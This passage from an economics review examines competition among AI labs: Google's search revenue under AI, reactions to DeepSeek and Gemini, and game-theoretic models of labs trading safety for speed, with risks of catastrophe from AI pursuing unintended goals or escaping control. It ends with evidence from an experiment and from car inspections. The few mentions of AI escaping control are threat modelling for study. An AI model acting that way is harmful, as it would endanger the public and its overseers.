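| July to September 2026 | $63.35 billion | 12% | Just under 50% |

AI Overviews seem to have done little damage to Google's advertising revenue. In October 2025, Google told investors that the overviews earned about as much from advertising as traditional search did, according to the call summary in StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*.

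In October 2026, Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, attributed slower growth in search revenue to "lower monetization" in AI Mode, according to a report by The Register quoted in Slashdot's *Google Struggling to Make AI Mode Searches Pay* (2026). Alphabet's shares fell by nearly 10%. Rijo (2026), in *Is AI Mode doomed?*, puts the loss of market value at $482 billion.

Schindler argued that AI Mode would pay off because most searches in it add to ordinary searches rather than replace them. Whether Google gains depends on how many ordinary searches it loses and how much less each AI search earns. Suppose 100 AI Mode searches replace 40 ordinary ones that would have earned $1 each. If each AI search earns 50 cents, Google earns $50 instead of $40. If each earns 30 cents, it earns only $30.

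But without AI Mode, Google might have lost some of those 40 ordinary searches to ChatGPT anyway. If it would have lost half of them, Google gave up only $20 by offering AI Mode, and even at 30 cents a search it comes out $10 ahead. The threat from a rival can therefore make it worthwhile to launch a product that earns less than the one it replaces.

In the third quarter of 2026, search advertising accounted for less than half of Alphabet's revenue for the first time, mainly because Google's cloud revenue doubled to $30.7 billion. If cloud revenue had stayed at the previous year's level, search would still have made up about 57% of the total. Landymore (2026), in *Google's Embrace of AI Is Backfiring Spectacularly*, treats the decline in search's share of revenue as a sign that the business is faltering, but Alphabet's operating income rose by 30%. Its net income fell by 24%, mostly because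 of losses on shares it held in other companies.

Other figures are more worrying. Google's search revenue barely rose between the second and third quarters of 2026, after rising about 4% between the same quarters of 2025. Clicks on Google's advertisements grew by 8% in the third quarter, compared with 11% over the first nine months of the year, according to Alphabet's filing (Rijo 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). One marketer told the New York Times that he had cut a client's monthly spending on search advertisements from $2,000 to $500 and moved the money to other sites, though one client is weak evidence about advertisers in general.

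Google was therefore right that a chatbot would earn less per search, but its search business has not collapsed. These totals do not show what Google would have earned if it had kept AI out of search while ChatGPT continued to grow.

### The response to DeepSeek

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through problems step by step before answering. It performed about as well as o1, OpenAI's best released model of that kind. DeepSeek had reported that computing for the final training run of R1's underlying model cost less than $6 million, excluding earlier experiments and staff. An opinion article in City Journal argued that R1 showed that dominance in AI was more fragile than markets and regulators had believed.

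OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to DeepSeek on 28 January by saying that the company would "pull up some releases" and that computing power mattered more than ever, according to BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype*. Three days later, OpenAI released a new model, o3-mini. OpenAI had announced the model in December and planned to release it by the end of January. By 17 January it had finished a version and begun the release process, according to BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?* DeepSeek could therefore have brought the release forward by a few days at most.

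OpenAI charged developers $4.40 per million tokens (words or parts of words) generated by o3-mini. That was 63% less than it had charged for its previous small model, but twice the $2.19 that DeepSeek charged for R1. Prices had been falling before R1 appeared. Korinek and Vipra report that OpenAI cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92% in less than 20 months, up to November 2024. They compare the market to Bertrand competition, in which firms with near-identical products undercut each other until the price barely covers the cost of serving one more customer.

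American companies increased their spending after R1's release, even though it offered a cheaper way to train models. Alphabet spent $52.5 billion on buildings and equipment in 2024. In February 2025, two weeks after the release, it planned to spend $75 billion that year, and by October it had raised the figure to between $91 billion and $93 billion, as Reuters' *Alphabet hikes capex again after earnings beat on strong ad, cloud demand* (2025) reports. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it spent $51.4 billion, almost as much as in all of 2024.

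DeepSeek may not have caused any of this increase. Pichai attributed the spending to customer demand, and Alphabet had been expanding its data centres before R1 became widely known. Still, a cheap rival gave American labs no reason to cut back. DeepSeek had published its methods, so a lab with far more chips could use those methods to get more from each chip.

By January 2025, it was too late for the American labs to preempt DeepSeek, because anyone could already download R1. Matching its low price would have reduced what the labs earned from their existing customers, and matching its openness would have cost them more. Pastor reports that soon after R1's release, Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had lost some of its lead and might have been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. OpenAI nevertheless waited until August 2025 to release open-weight language models, and it kept its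 most capable models closed.

This looks like cannibalization, since customers who can download a company's best model have less reason to pay for access to it. Meta faced less of a conflict. Korinek and Vipra explain that it could give away its Llama models because it made its money from social media advertising, not from selling access to models. OpenAI also had a safety reason to keep its best models closed, because a company cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. Its delay alone does not show which reason mattered more.

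### OpenAI's code red

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025 and put it into its search engine the same day. On 1 December, Altman told OpenAI's staff that it was a critical time for ChatGPT and declared a "code red". He called for a "surge" of work on the product, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025).

OpenAI planned for its "code red" to last eight weeks. It temporarily moved staff between teams and held daily calls about making ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*. It also postponed advertising, a larger shopping service and, to a lesser extent, AI agents, all of which it had been counting on for revenue.

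At the time, ChatGPT had more than 800 million users a week. Google's Gemini app had 650 million a month, up from 450 million in July. The actual gap was wider, because a monthly count includes people who open an app only once or twice. OpenAI was no longer ahead among business customers. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic had 40% of that market, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. OpenAI disputed the estimate and noted that Menlo had invested in Anthropic.

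OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.2, in the second week of December and an image generator a few days later. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the company had been preparing GPT-5.2 for months and that the code red had not determined its release date, although the extra staff and attention had helped. As with o3-mini, the release date is weak evidence of a reaction. The postponed projects are stronger evidence, because OpenAI gave up expected income to work on something else.

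Cannibalization did not hold OpenAI back in this case. Its subscribers pay for ChatGPT rather than for a particular model, so a better model helps keep them without competing with anything else OpenAI sells them. Google lacked this advantage in 2022, when its chatbot threatened the advertising revenue that paid for its search engine.

Altman described his aim in terms close to preemption: "You just don't let any competitor get oxygen." But Google had been selling AI models for years and was far richer than OpenAI, so OpenAI could not keep it out. OpenAI behaved more like the leader in the race models, which tries harder as a follower catches up. Kahn and colleagues report that OpenAI had declared earlier code reds over DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude.

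Google also had the cost advantage. It had tens of billions of dollars in cash, and its nine products with more than a billion users each let it offer Gemini to people who had never looked for a chatbot. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and colleagues that if Google's models became better than OpenAI's, OpenAI would lose its business of selling model access to developers. Google might also give Gemini away, which would threaten ChatGPT's subscriptions.

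### Do new models cannibalize old ones?

In disk drives, cannibalization explained at least 57% of the incumbents' delay. It is probably a much weaker reason for frontier labs to delay, because their models soon lose customers to rivals' newer ones. When Korinek and Vipra compared the four leading labs' top models in November 2024, each had been released or updated within the previous three months. OpenAI repeatedly issued an update shortly after a rival took first place in the ranking, as Google did in August 2024.

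Suppose a model earns a lab 10 a month and its successor would earn 12. If the old model kept earning 10, replacing it would add 24 to the lab's income over a year. Now suppose a rival's release will cut the old model's income to 2 a month after three months. The old model would then earn 48 over the year, while a successor good enough to keep its customers would earn 144, so replacing it would add 96. If the successor cost 60 to develop, the lab would develop it only if it faced the rival's release.

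A lab in this position loses little by making its own model obsolete, since a rival would soon do so anyway. This is an inference from how quickly models lose ground, not a measurement like Igami's. It also assumes the successor keeps its income for the whole year, which a rival's next release could prevent.

The same rapid turnover makes it hard to preempt rivals by releasing a model first. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, when OpenAI already had GPT-4, and 17 months later xAI's model ranked among the top three. Reserving computing power may preempt rivals for longer, because they cannot use chips, electricity and data centres that another company has already secured. Alphabet's filing for the third quarter of 2026 lists $1.08 trillion in future commitments, some of which run beyond 2031. But a company might sign the same contracts just because it expected demand to keep growing, so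 their size does not show that Alphabet wants to keep rivals out.

### Will the established technology companies win anyway?

Some observers expect the large technology companies to absorb AI, however quickly the newcomers improve their models. Scott Anthony, who teaches strategy at Dartmouth College, argues that successful disruptors have a business model that incumbents struggle to copy. In *I left consulting to begin teaching at Dartmouth*, Anthony (2025) thinks Amazon, Microsoft or Google could easily copy the business models of OpenAI and Anthropic. Unless that changes, he expects the two labs to remain independent for only a limited time.

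Corrigan (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* by looking at the costs of the business. Google owns data centres, designs its own chips, trains its own models and can offer them to the public through products it controls. Anthropic has to rent or buy much of this from other companies, some of which compete with it. In early 2024, Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had about two thirds of the world cloud computing market.

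Corrigan uses OpenAI as an example of what a company can give up because of this dependence. By one estimate, OpenAI was spending $700,000 a day to run ChatGPT while it was still free. In January 2023, it accepted $10 billion in cash and computing credits from Microsoft. In return, OpenAI made Microsoft its only cloud provider and promised it 75% of OpenAI's profits until Microsoft had recovered its investment, and 49% after that.

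Google's results since then support part of this argument. By October 2026, the Gemini app had a billion users. Google's cloud revenue has also doubled, which shows that it can profit from AI when other companies build the products, because it sells them computing power.

OpenAI and Anthropic are both still at the frontier in late 2026, although Corrigan called OpenAI's triumph "short-lived". If Menlo's estimate is roughly right, Anthropic led the business market in 2025 without a search engine, phone operating system or office suite to sell its models through. A company choosing a tool for its programmers can compare several models and has less reason than a casual user to accept whichever one comes with its existing software.

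Anthony's argument also leaves out how copying a newcomer can hurt an incumbent's existing business. Google found it easy to build a chatbot and sell subscriptions to it, but adding the same technology to search was harder because there it competed with an unusually profitable product. Thomas Monteiro, an analyst at Investing.com, told the New York Times that this transition was "a lot harder" than Google's management had expected.

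Established companies can pay for more of their AI development from existing profits than challengers can, but the cost is now high even for them. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet earned $40.6 billion in operating income and spent $51.4 billion on buildings and equipment. If investors became less willing to finance AI, Alphabet could continue at a slower pace, while a lab without another large business might have to cut back severely or sell itself.

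If the large companies absorbed the newcomers, the pace of AI development would depend on how strongly the large companies competed with one another. Corrigan writes that AT&T, while it dominated American telephone service, invented the answering machine and the speakerphone but kept them off the market for fear of harming its main business. Google could not safely hold back AI search in the same way as long as Microsoft or Meta might offer it.

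## What do economic models say about racing and safety spending?

An AI lab can use its money, staff and computing power to get ahead of its rivals or to make its systems safer. Economists have modelled how competing labs divide their resources between these two aims when the winner would gain a great deal and a careless winner could cause a disaster. In most of these models, the labs have no existing product to protect, so they slow down only to reduce risk.

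### A worked example

A small made-up model illustrates the conflict between speed and safety. Suppose each of n equal labs splits its budget between the two. A lab's chance of winning is its share of total spending on speed. If the winner spent a fraction s of its budget on speed, it avoids disaster with probability 1 − s. The winner earns 1 if it avoids disaster and 0 if it doesn't, and the losers earn 0 either way.

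If one lab puts a share x into speed and each of the others puts s, the first lab can expect to earn

Expected payoff = [x ÷ (x + (n − 1)s)] × (1 − x)

More speed raises the first factor, the chance of winning, and lowers the second, the chance that winning is worth anything. The lab does best where the two effects balance in proportion:

1/x − 1/(x + (n − 1)s) = 1/(1 − x)

In equilibrium no lab can gain by changing its share alone. Since the labs are identical, x then equals s, and the left side becomes (n − 1)/(ns). Solving for s gives

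s = (n − 1) ÷ (2n − 1)

This share is also the probability of disaster.

| Number of labs | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 2/5 |
| 5 | 4/9 |

A lab with no rivals wins however slowly it goes, so it spends almost nothing on speed. Adding a second lab causes most of the increase in risk, and further labs push the risk towards one half.

The labs would all prefer a slower race. Two labs that each put 10% into speed would expect to earn 0.45, compared with 0.33 in equilibrium. But either lab could then raise its own share to 20% and expect 0.53, so they would need some way to hold each other to the slower pace.

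The example assumes that the winner takes everything, that safety work always slows a lab down, and that a disaster ruins every lab. The answer depends largely on these assumptions, and the research models differ mainly in which of them they include.

### What labs know about each other

Later work on AI racing often starts from the model in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds losing. A rival's safe success is as bad for a team as a disaster if enmity is 1, and as good as the team's own success if enmity is 0.

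Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If capabilities range from 0 to R, cutting safety by a small amount d raises a team's chance of winning by d/R. Winning instead of losing is worth the safety level s times the enmity e, so the team gains dse/R. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added d to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

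s = R ÷ (e × n)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. Teams therefore take more care when skill matters more than cutting corners, when they mind losing less, and when they have fewer rivals.

The surprising result concerns information. The formulas in Armstrong and colleagues give these probabilities of disaster:

| Case | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
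|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, range 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, range 2, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, range 0.5, enmity 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the first case, two ignorant teams take every precaution. If they know each other's capabilities, the better team sets its safety level equal to its lead, because if it took any more care, the runner-up could win by taking less. A team that leads by 0.1 therefore runs a 90% risk of disaster. A team that leads by 1.5 is completely safe, but no safer than one that leads by 1, so lopsided races do not offset the risk in close ones.

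In this model, teams that know no one's capability, not even their own, are never in more danger than teams that know more. But teams that know only their own capability can be in more danger than teams that know everyone's, as in the last row. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams lowers the risk if capability matters enough, because only weak teams cut corners on safety and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

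The information result depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins, however small the lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, a related model of competing states, finds that races are usually more dangerous when small leads matter more. It also finds that information about rivals can reduce the danger as well as increase it, since states that discover they are far apart may compete less. If luck plays a large part in AI research, a lab that learns it is slightly behind has less reason to abandon its precautions, and the case for secrecy is weaker.

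### Does adding labs always make the race riskier?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts resources towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

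Their model also has a critical number of firms, below which firms expect to benefit from achieving AGI. When there are more firms than that, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, that this happens because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

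The worked example has a similar turning point if a disaster costs every lab 1 on top of the lost prize. The equilibrium share spent on speed is then (n − 1) ÷ (3n − 1). Each lab expects to earn 0.20 in a two-lab race, earn nothing in a three-lab race, and lose 0.09 in a four-lab race. But a lab that left the four-lab race would still face the risk created by the other three. It would expect to lose 0.25 even after they slowed down a little, so it stays in.

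A lab leader who calls AI dangerous and builds it anyway may therefore be sincere. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that such a lab might also welcome a rule that binds everyone. The lab would support the rule out of self-interest, to avoid catastrophe, whereas Blockbuster delayed to protect its rental shops.

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more resources per firm always make AGI arrive sooner, but they can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, depending on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms spend some of them on safety. Limiting access to computing power could therefore increase the risk in a market with two or three labs, and Dziuda suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain. Applying this advice would require knowing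 whether the industry is above or below the critical number, which nobody has measured.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reaches a different conclusion about the number of rivals. It starts from the wartime race for the atomic bomb, when some physicists feared that a single explosion might ignite the atmosphere. In the model, a catastrophe occurs if any player goes beyond an unknown threshold, so only the least careful player affects the risk. Anyone more careful than that player gives up strength without reducing the risk. All players therefore choose the same level of restraint, and the player that values winning most determines that level.

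In this model, a single developer is safest. When the prize is small compared with the harm from a catastrophe, two rivals are the most reckless, and adding more rivals reduces the recklessness because a small step beyond the others is less likely to change who wins. The pressure to take that step is then proportional to (N − 1) ÷ N², where N is the number of players, which gives 0.25 for two players, 0.22 for three and 0.16 for five. If the prize equals the harm, the pressure is the same for two rivals as for three, and if the prize is larger still, two rivals are no longer the worst case.

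In Polborn's model, an additional lab adds danger of its own only if it is the most reckless. That would be realistic if all systems above some level of power were dangerous and all weaker ones were safe. But labs can also make separate mistakes in training and security, which makes each new lab another possible source of disaster. The models therefore reach opposite results partly because they assume different causes of catastrophe.

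The size of the catastrophe affects what labs do in some of these models but not in others. In the worked example, the extra loss of 1 lowers the risk with two labs from 33% to 20%, because the winner's caution determines whether disaster happens. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the risk appears in every player's payoff and cancels out of the decision about when to deploy. If a lab expects the same catastrophe whether it or its rival deploys first, even an enormous one gives it no reason to wait.

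### The prize and the hazard externality

None of these models estimates how many months a race might save or add. The economist Li Gan calculates this for one scenario in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The scenario covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose how much of their computing power to use for capability research. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest is used to serve customers.

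The danger rises with AI's capability and speed of progress, and falls as safety knowledge accumulates. A year of safety research reduces the danger at every later level of capability by about 64%, so delay is valuable. If labs learned nothing from safety research, a slower takeoff would only expose the world to dangerous systems for longer, so the labs would not choose to slow down and a common rule would not require it.

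| Three labs | Computing power used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| No hazard externality | 3.1% | About 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule in the last row sets the same research share for every lab to maximise their joint value. It is based only on the labs' own potential losses, so a rule that also included harm to the public could be stricter. Even so, it almost stops capability research at first. The takeoff still ends in under six years because computing power doubles every six months. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months, the probability of catastrophe would be 47% instead of 6%.

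Gan explains the difference between racing and the common rule by how much danger a month of delay must remove before a lab accepts it. Here, 1% means a reduction of 0.01 in the total hazard, which is roughly one percentage point of probability when risks are small. Under the common rule, the month must remove only 0.25%, which compensates the labs for receiving their money later.

A racing lab wants more protection in return for the same wait because of the hazard externality, the part of the risk from its speed that falls on others. A catastrophe would destroy the value of all three labs, but each lab considers only its own third of the loss, so it wants three times as much protection, or 0.75%.

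Competition for the commercial lead raises the requirement much further. A lab that waits a month while its rivals do not is less likely to win that lead, which adds 7.5 percentage points and brings the total to about 8.3%. Under a common rule, this increase disappears because all the labs are delayed equally and their odds of winning stay the same.

The contest and the externality reinforce each other, because a lab that ignores two thirds of the harm will run three times as much risk for any advantage, including a better chance at the prize. The share of the difference between racing and the common rule that is due to the contest therefore depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the difference. If every lab first had to count the full loss it might cause, the probability would fall to 33%, and removing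 the contest would then account for only 39% of the difference. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for about 65%.

### Where the 75% and the 18 months come from

Gan took both numbers from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals by a forecasting group, so neither is a finding about real labs. He also assumed that racing labs would put half of their computing power into capability research, and then chose the value of a head start that would make them do so. At that value, a year's lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. The contest looks large partly because the other motives in the model are too weak to produce the assumed 50% without it.

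The results depend on the inputs. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, and the contest's average share of the difference falls from 65% to 44%. If that full-speed probability is below about 12%, impatience and the hazard externality are enough to push labs beyond the assumed 50%, so the race can be explained without a contest. If a head start is half as decisive as in the main scenario, the takeoff takes 29 months and the probability of catastrophe is 49%.

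Racing is more dangerous than the common rule in all these cases. That result is more robust than any of the percentages, but it still depends on the assumption that time spent on safety research makes later systems much safer.

In Gan's model, the probability that the race ends in catastrophe rises from 53% with two labs to 81% with four or five. These figures assume that the total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each extra lab adds its own danger instead, labs sometimes slow down as rivals join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

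### Why restraint by one lab achieves little

Suppose one of the three labs cuts its capability research to the 0.06% that the common rule would set. Its rivals cut back too, but only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three. The first lab's own systems are much safer, but the other two labs are still advancing quickly, and either could cause the catastrophe. The first lab also gives up most of its chance of winning the prize.

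The rivals' response depends on the size of the prize. In a nearly even race between three labs, they slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab would keep anyway, and speed up if it is worth less. UChicago Harris describes a more hopeful result from the model of Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues, in which competitors slow down when one firm convincingly commits to caution. The commitment has to be convincing because, as Gan finds, a lab moving at the common rule's pace would gain by speeding up again.

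Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin* that both *Racing to the precipice* and *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* are static, so a lab in these models cannot see a rival slow down and then respond. Labs in Gan's model also choose one research share for the whole period. These models are therefore better for showing why a pledge by a single lab is weak than for predicting how restraint might spread.

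In Gan's model, spending more on safety without limiting speed only partly reduces the risk of catastrophe. When Gan raised the share of computing power that every lab spent on safety from 5% to 25%, the racing labs put the other 75% into capability research and left nothing for customers. The probability of catastrophe fell from 75% to 54%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, it was 4%. In the model, the White House accord of September 2026 would not slow the race, because it provides for safety audits but no speed limit.

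When safety research becomes more productive, labs similarly give up some of the safety gain by moving faster. If the same effort produced 25% more safety knowledge, the risk would fall to 63% at the old speed, but only to 66% once the labs speed up.

### Why publishing everything would slow the race

In Gan's model, the labs would also slow to the same pace as under the common rule if they all published every capability finding immediately. They would then all work from the same knowledge, so no lab could get ahead and there would be no race.

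Publishing research would also remove the hazard externality. With three labs, each provides a third of the research that moves all of them forward. If one lab does slightly more research, it brings its own arrival forward by only a third as much as it would if the research were private, and the shared danger rises in the same proportion. The lab therefore weighs the whole added danger against the whole gain in time, as it would under a common rule.

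This is consistent with the finding that information about rivals can be dangerous. In *Racing to the precipice*, teams learn how capable their rivals are but cannot use what the rivals know. Learning that it is narrowly behind gives a lab a reason to cut corners, but receiving the leader's discoveries removes that reason because the lab is no longer behind.

Real releases are much less open than the ideal. DeepSeek publishes its models after finishing them, so it can still get a head start, and any lab can keep its best research private. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the same findings. His model treats the danger mainly as AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Publishing everything could increase the danger of criminals or hostile states misusing AI, even while the labs slow down.

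### If losing costs less

Labs have less reason to cut corners on safety if the loser also does reasonably well. Suppose, in the original worked example, that a losing lab gets half the value of the prize whenever the winner avoids disaster. With two labs, the risk of disaster falls from 33% to 20%, the same as if the harm from a disaster doubled.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) examines a contract that could make winning the AI race matter less. Labs would promise in advance to donate a large part of any extraordinary AI profits to good causes. A losing lab might still care about those causes, which would make losing less bad.

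They add the promise to the model by Armstrong and his colleagues, where it works like a reduction in enmity. Without the promise, two teams with a capability range of 2, full enmity and public information have a 42% risk of disaster. If the teams pledge half of the prize and value a donated dollar at 60 cents of their own, the risk in the model falls to 28%.

Bova and colleagues find that labs often benefit from signing a contract to give up some of their profits, because each lab becomes more likely to survive to earn any. The benefit is greatest when the race is dangerous. They suggest that the contract should take effect only once all competitors have signed. Enforcing it would be harder, since a company that won the race might be powerful enough to ignore it.

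Falling behind may already hurt a lab less than the models assume. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have overtaken one another repeatedly, and all still sell AI. If that continues, a value near the lower end of Gan's range for a head start would be more realistic. But a lab that believes the next breakthrough will be decisive will still behave as if the winner takes everything.

### If a launch reveals the danger

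Competition can also make firms wait too long. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two firms that can launch an AI product now or test it privately and decide later. An early launch wins a larger market share. It also shows everyone whether the product is safe, so the firm can withdraw an unsafe one and prevent further harm.

If private tests are accurate, launching early teaches the firms little, and they would jointly do better to wait. They may launch early anyway because neither wants to be second. An early launch is more likely when the firms use similar technology, since a head start is most valuable when both products turn out to be safe.

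If private tests are poor, the firms can learn much more from a real launch, and each may prefer that the other take the risk. Both may then wait even when they would jointly earn more by launching. This delay doesn't protect old profits or the public. Google may have benefited by learning from OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT without taking the risk itself, whether or not it had planned to wait for a rival.

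The result depends on firms being able to withdraw a dangerous product in time. They can withdraw a chatbot that gives bad advice, but perhaps not a system that has escaped their control or a model that people have already downloaded. Choi and colleagues also assume that firms bear only part of the harm they cause. Better-designed liability, they suggest, could bring firms' interests closer to the public's, but liability alone would not remove the advantage of launching first.

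### If customers pay for safety

In the racing models, safety is a cost that brings no sales. But business customers may pay more for a system that causes fewer accidents. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing companies. In one example, a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking. This hurts the agency's reputation, so the agency has a reason to train the model further or pay the provider for a safer one.

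In this model, additional safety training reduces accidents without making the AI less useful, so the provider can charge more for access. Competition also leads the travel agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others.

The provider may still spend too little. Suppose ten agencies each lose $1 million a year to accidents, and the provider could halve these losses by spending $4 million a year. The agencies would save $5 million, more than the cost. But if the provider could collect only half of the savings through higher fees, it would earn $2.5 million, so it would not invest. The agencies could together pay the remaining $1.5 million and still be better off, but in Tsoy's model each bargains separately and they make no such payment.

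In the model, a minimum safety standard raises safety spending, though a very strict one could make the AI unprofitable to sell or to use. The provider spends at least as much on safety with a subscription as with a charge for each unit of text, because a subscription lets it collect more of the value customers get from the AI.

Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risk, so his result does not contradict the racing models. Customers pay to avoid losses they would bear themselves and can foresee. A travel agency will pay for fewer wrong answers, but it gains little by paying extra to lower a small chance of a worldwide disaster, most of whose victims would not be its customers. The agency also cannot easily tell whether the money reduced the risk. Tsoy's main model has only one provider, so it cannot show whether rivalry between AI labs would strengthen or weaken their response to customers.

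*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) similarly argues that fierce competition should lead AI companies to spend considerable amounts on preventing many types of accident, but that they neglect research on unlikely catastrophes. It adds that safety spending is hard to separate from spending on a better product. A lab could therefore report a growing safety budget that goes mostly to making its chatbot more reliable, while doing less work on the risks that economic models of racing describe.

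## What evidence is there that competition lowers safety effort?

The racing models assume that AI labs will cut safety work to get ahead. Evidence on whether people and companies do this comes from a laboratory game, other industries and the AI labs' own conduct.

### A race game for two players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online and had each play a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development at the same time. A safe choice moved a player one step forward, and an unsafe choice one and a half steps. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately:

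| Player's choice | Payoff if the rival is safe | Payoff if the rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. When it ended, the player in front won 100 units, worth £2, or the two players split the prize if they were level. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

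Under these rules, a player can gain by taking a small risk. Suppose the game lasts nine rounds and the maximum risk is 90%. Two players who always choose safe earn 59 each. If one of them chooses unsafe once, that player wins by half a step and earns 110.4 with a 10% risk of losing it, for an expected value of about 99. If both always choose unsafe, each can expect less than 7. With a maximum risk of 10%, however, two players who always choose unsafe can expect 61 each, slightly more than if both always chose safe.

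The main analysis covers 338 people, who chose the unsafe option 58% of the time after the first round. The data did not support the predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Players chose the unsafe option about 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and how much risk they took in a separate gamble did not predict their choices.

Players in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose the unsafe option 64% of the time. But 69% of them came from South Africa, compared with 23% of players in the 60% group. Once the analysis accounts for nationality and other personal traits, the difference in unsafe choices between the two groups is no longer statistically significant.

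The more interesting results come from unplanned analyses. The odds that a player chose the unsafe option were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had done so in the previous round. For a player who would otherwise choose it half the time, this raises the probability to about 70%. Some of this may reflect pairs in which both players were reckless from the start. In a model that allows for such differences between pairs, the link is weaker and falls just short of statistical significance.

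The finding in the study's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, is less robust. After rounds in which both players had chosen safe, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, but this effect is statistically significant only if the analysis also includes the player's first choice. After a player had chosen unsafe, the pattern reversed, and players chose unsafe more often the further ahead they were.

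The game's rules could also produce this result even if players did not fear losing. Only a winner can suffer a setback, so a player with no hope of catching up risks nothing by choosing the unsafe option and earns more each round. In the AI race, however, a lab that has fallen behind can still cause a disaster.

This experiment is weak evidence about companies. Every player had a rival, so it cannot show what adding a rival does. The bonus was at most £5, the harm fell only on the player who took the risk, and nobody had colleagues who might object. A small game can still show how people respond to incentives they understand, and these players seem to have paid more attention to their rival than to the size of the risk. Copying a rival can also support caution. In a simplified version of the game with a 90% maximum risk, the only stable strategy is to start safe and then copy the rival's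 last move.

### Inspectors who compete for customers

Car inspections offer much stronger evidence. New York State licenses private garages to test vehicle emissions at fixed prices. A garage that illegally passes a car with high emissions may keep a customer who spends thousands of dollars a year on repairs and servicing, while other people are exposed to the pollution.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analysed 28 million car tests at more than 11,000 garages in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013). A garage's pass rate was about 0.07 percentage points higher for each additional competitor within 0.2 miles. Since about 7% of cars fail, roughly one in every 100 cars that should have failed would pass. The first competitor had about three times this effect, and pass rates kept rising until a garage had five or six competitors.

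Three comparisons make it unlikely that the result is explained by garages clustering where people drive cleaner cars. Garages that tested only company or government fleets had no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby. Competition also had almost no effect on cars from 2001 onwards, whose test was harder to manipulate, or on luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages.

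New garages responded most strongly to competition. Each additional rival raised their pass rate by about 0.29 points, compared with 0.07 for established garages. New garages were stricter than established ones when they had no rivals nearby, and the estimates imply that they became more lenient than established ones only when they had at least five rivals. About three quarters of new garages stopped testing within two years, so they badly needed customers.

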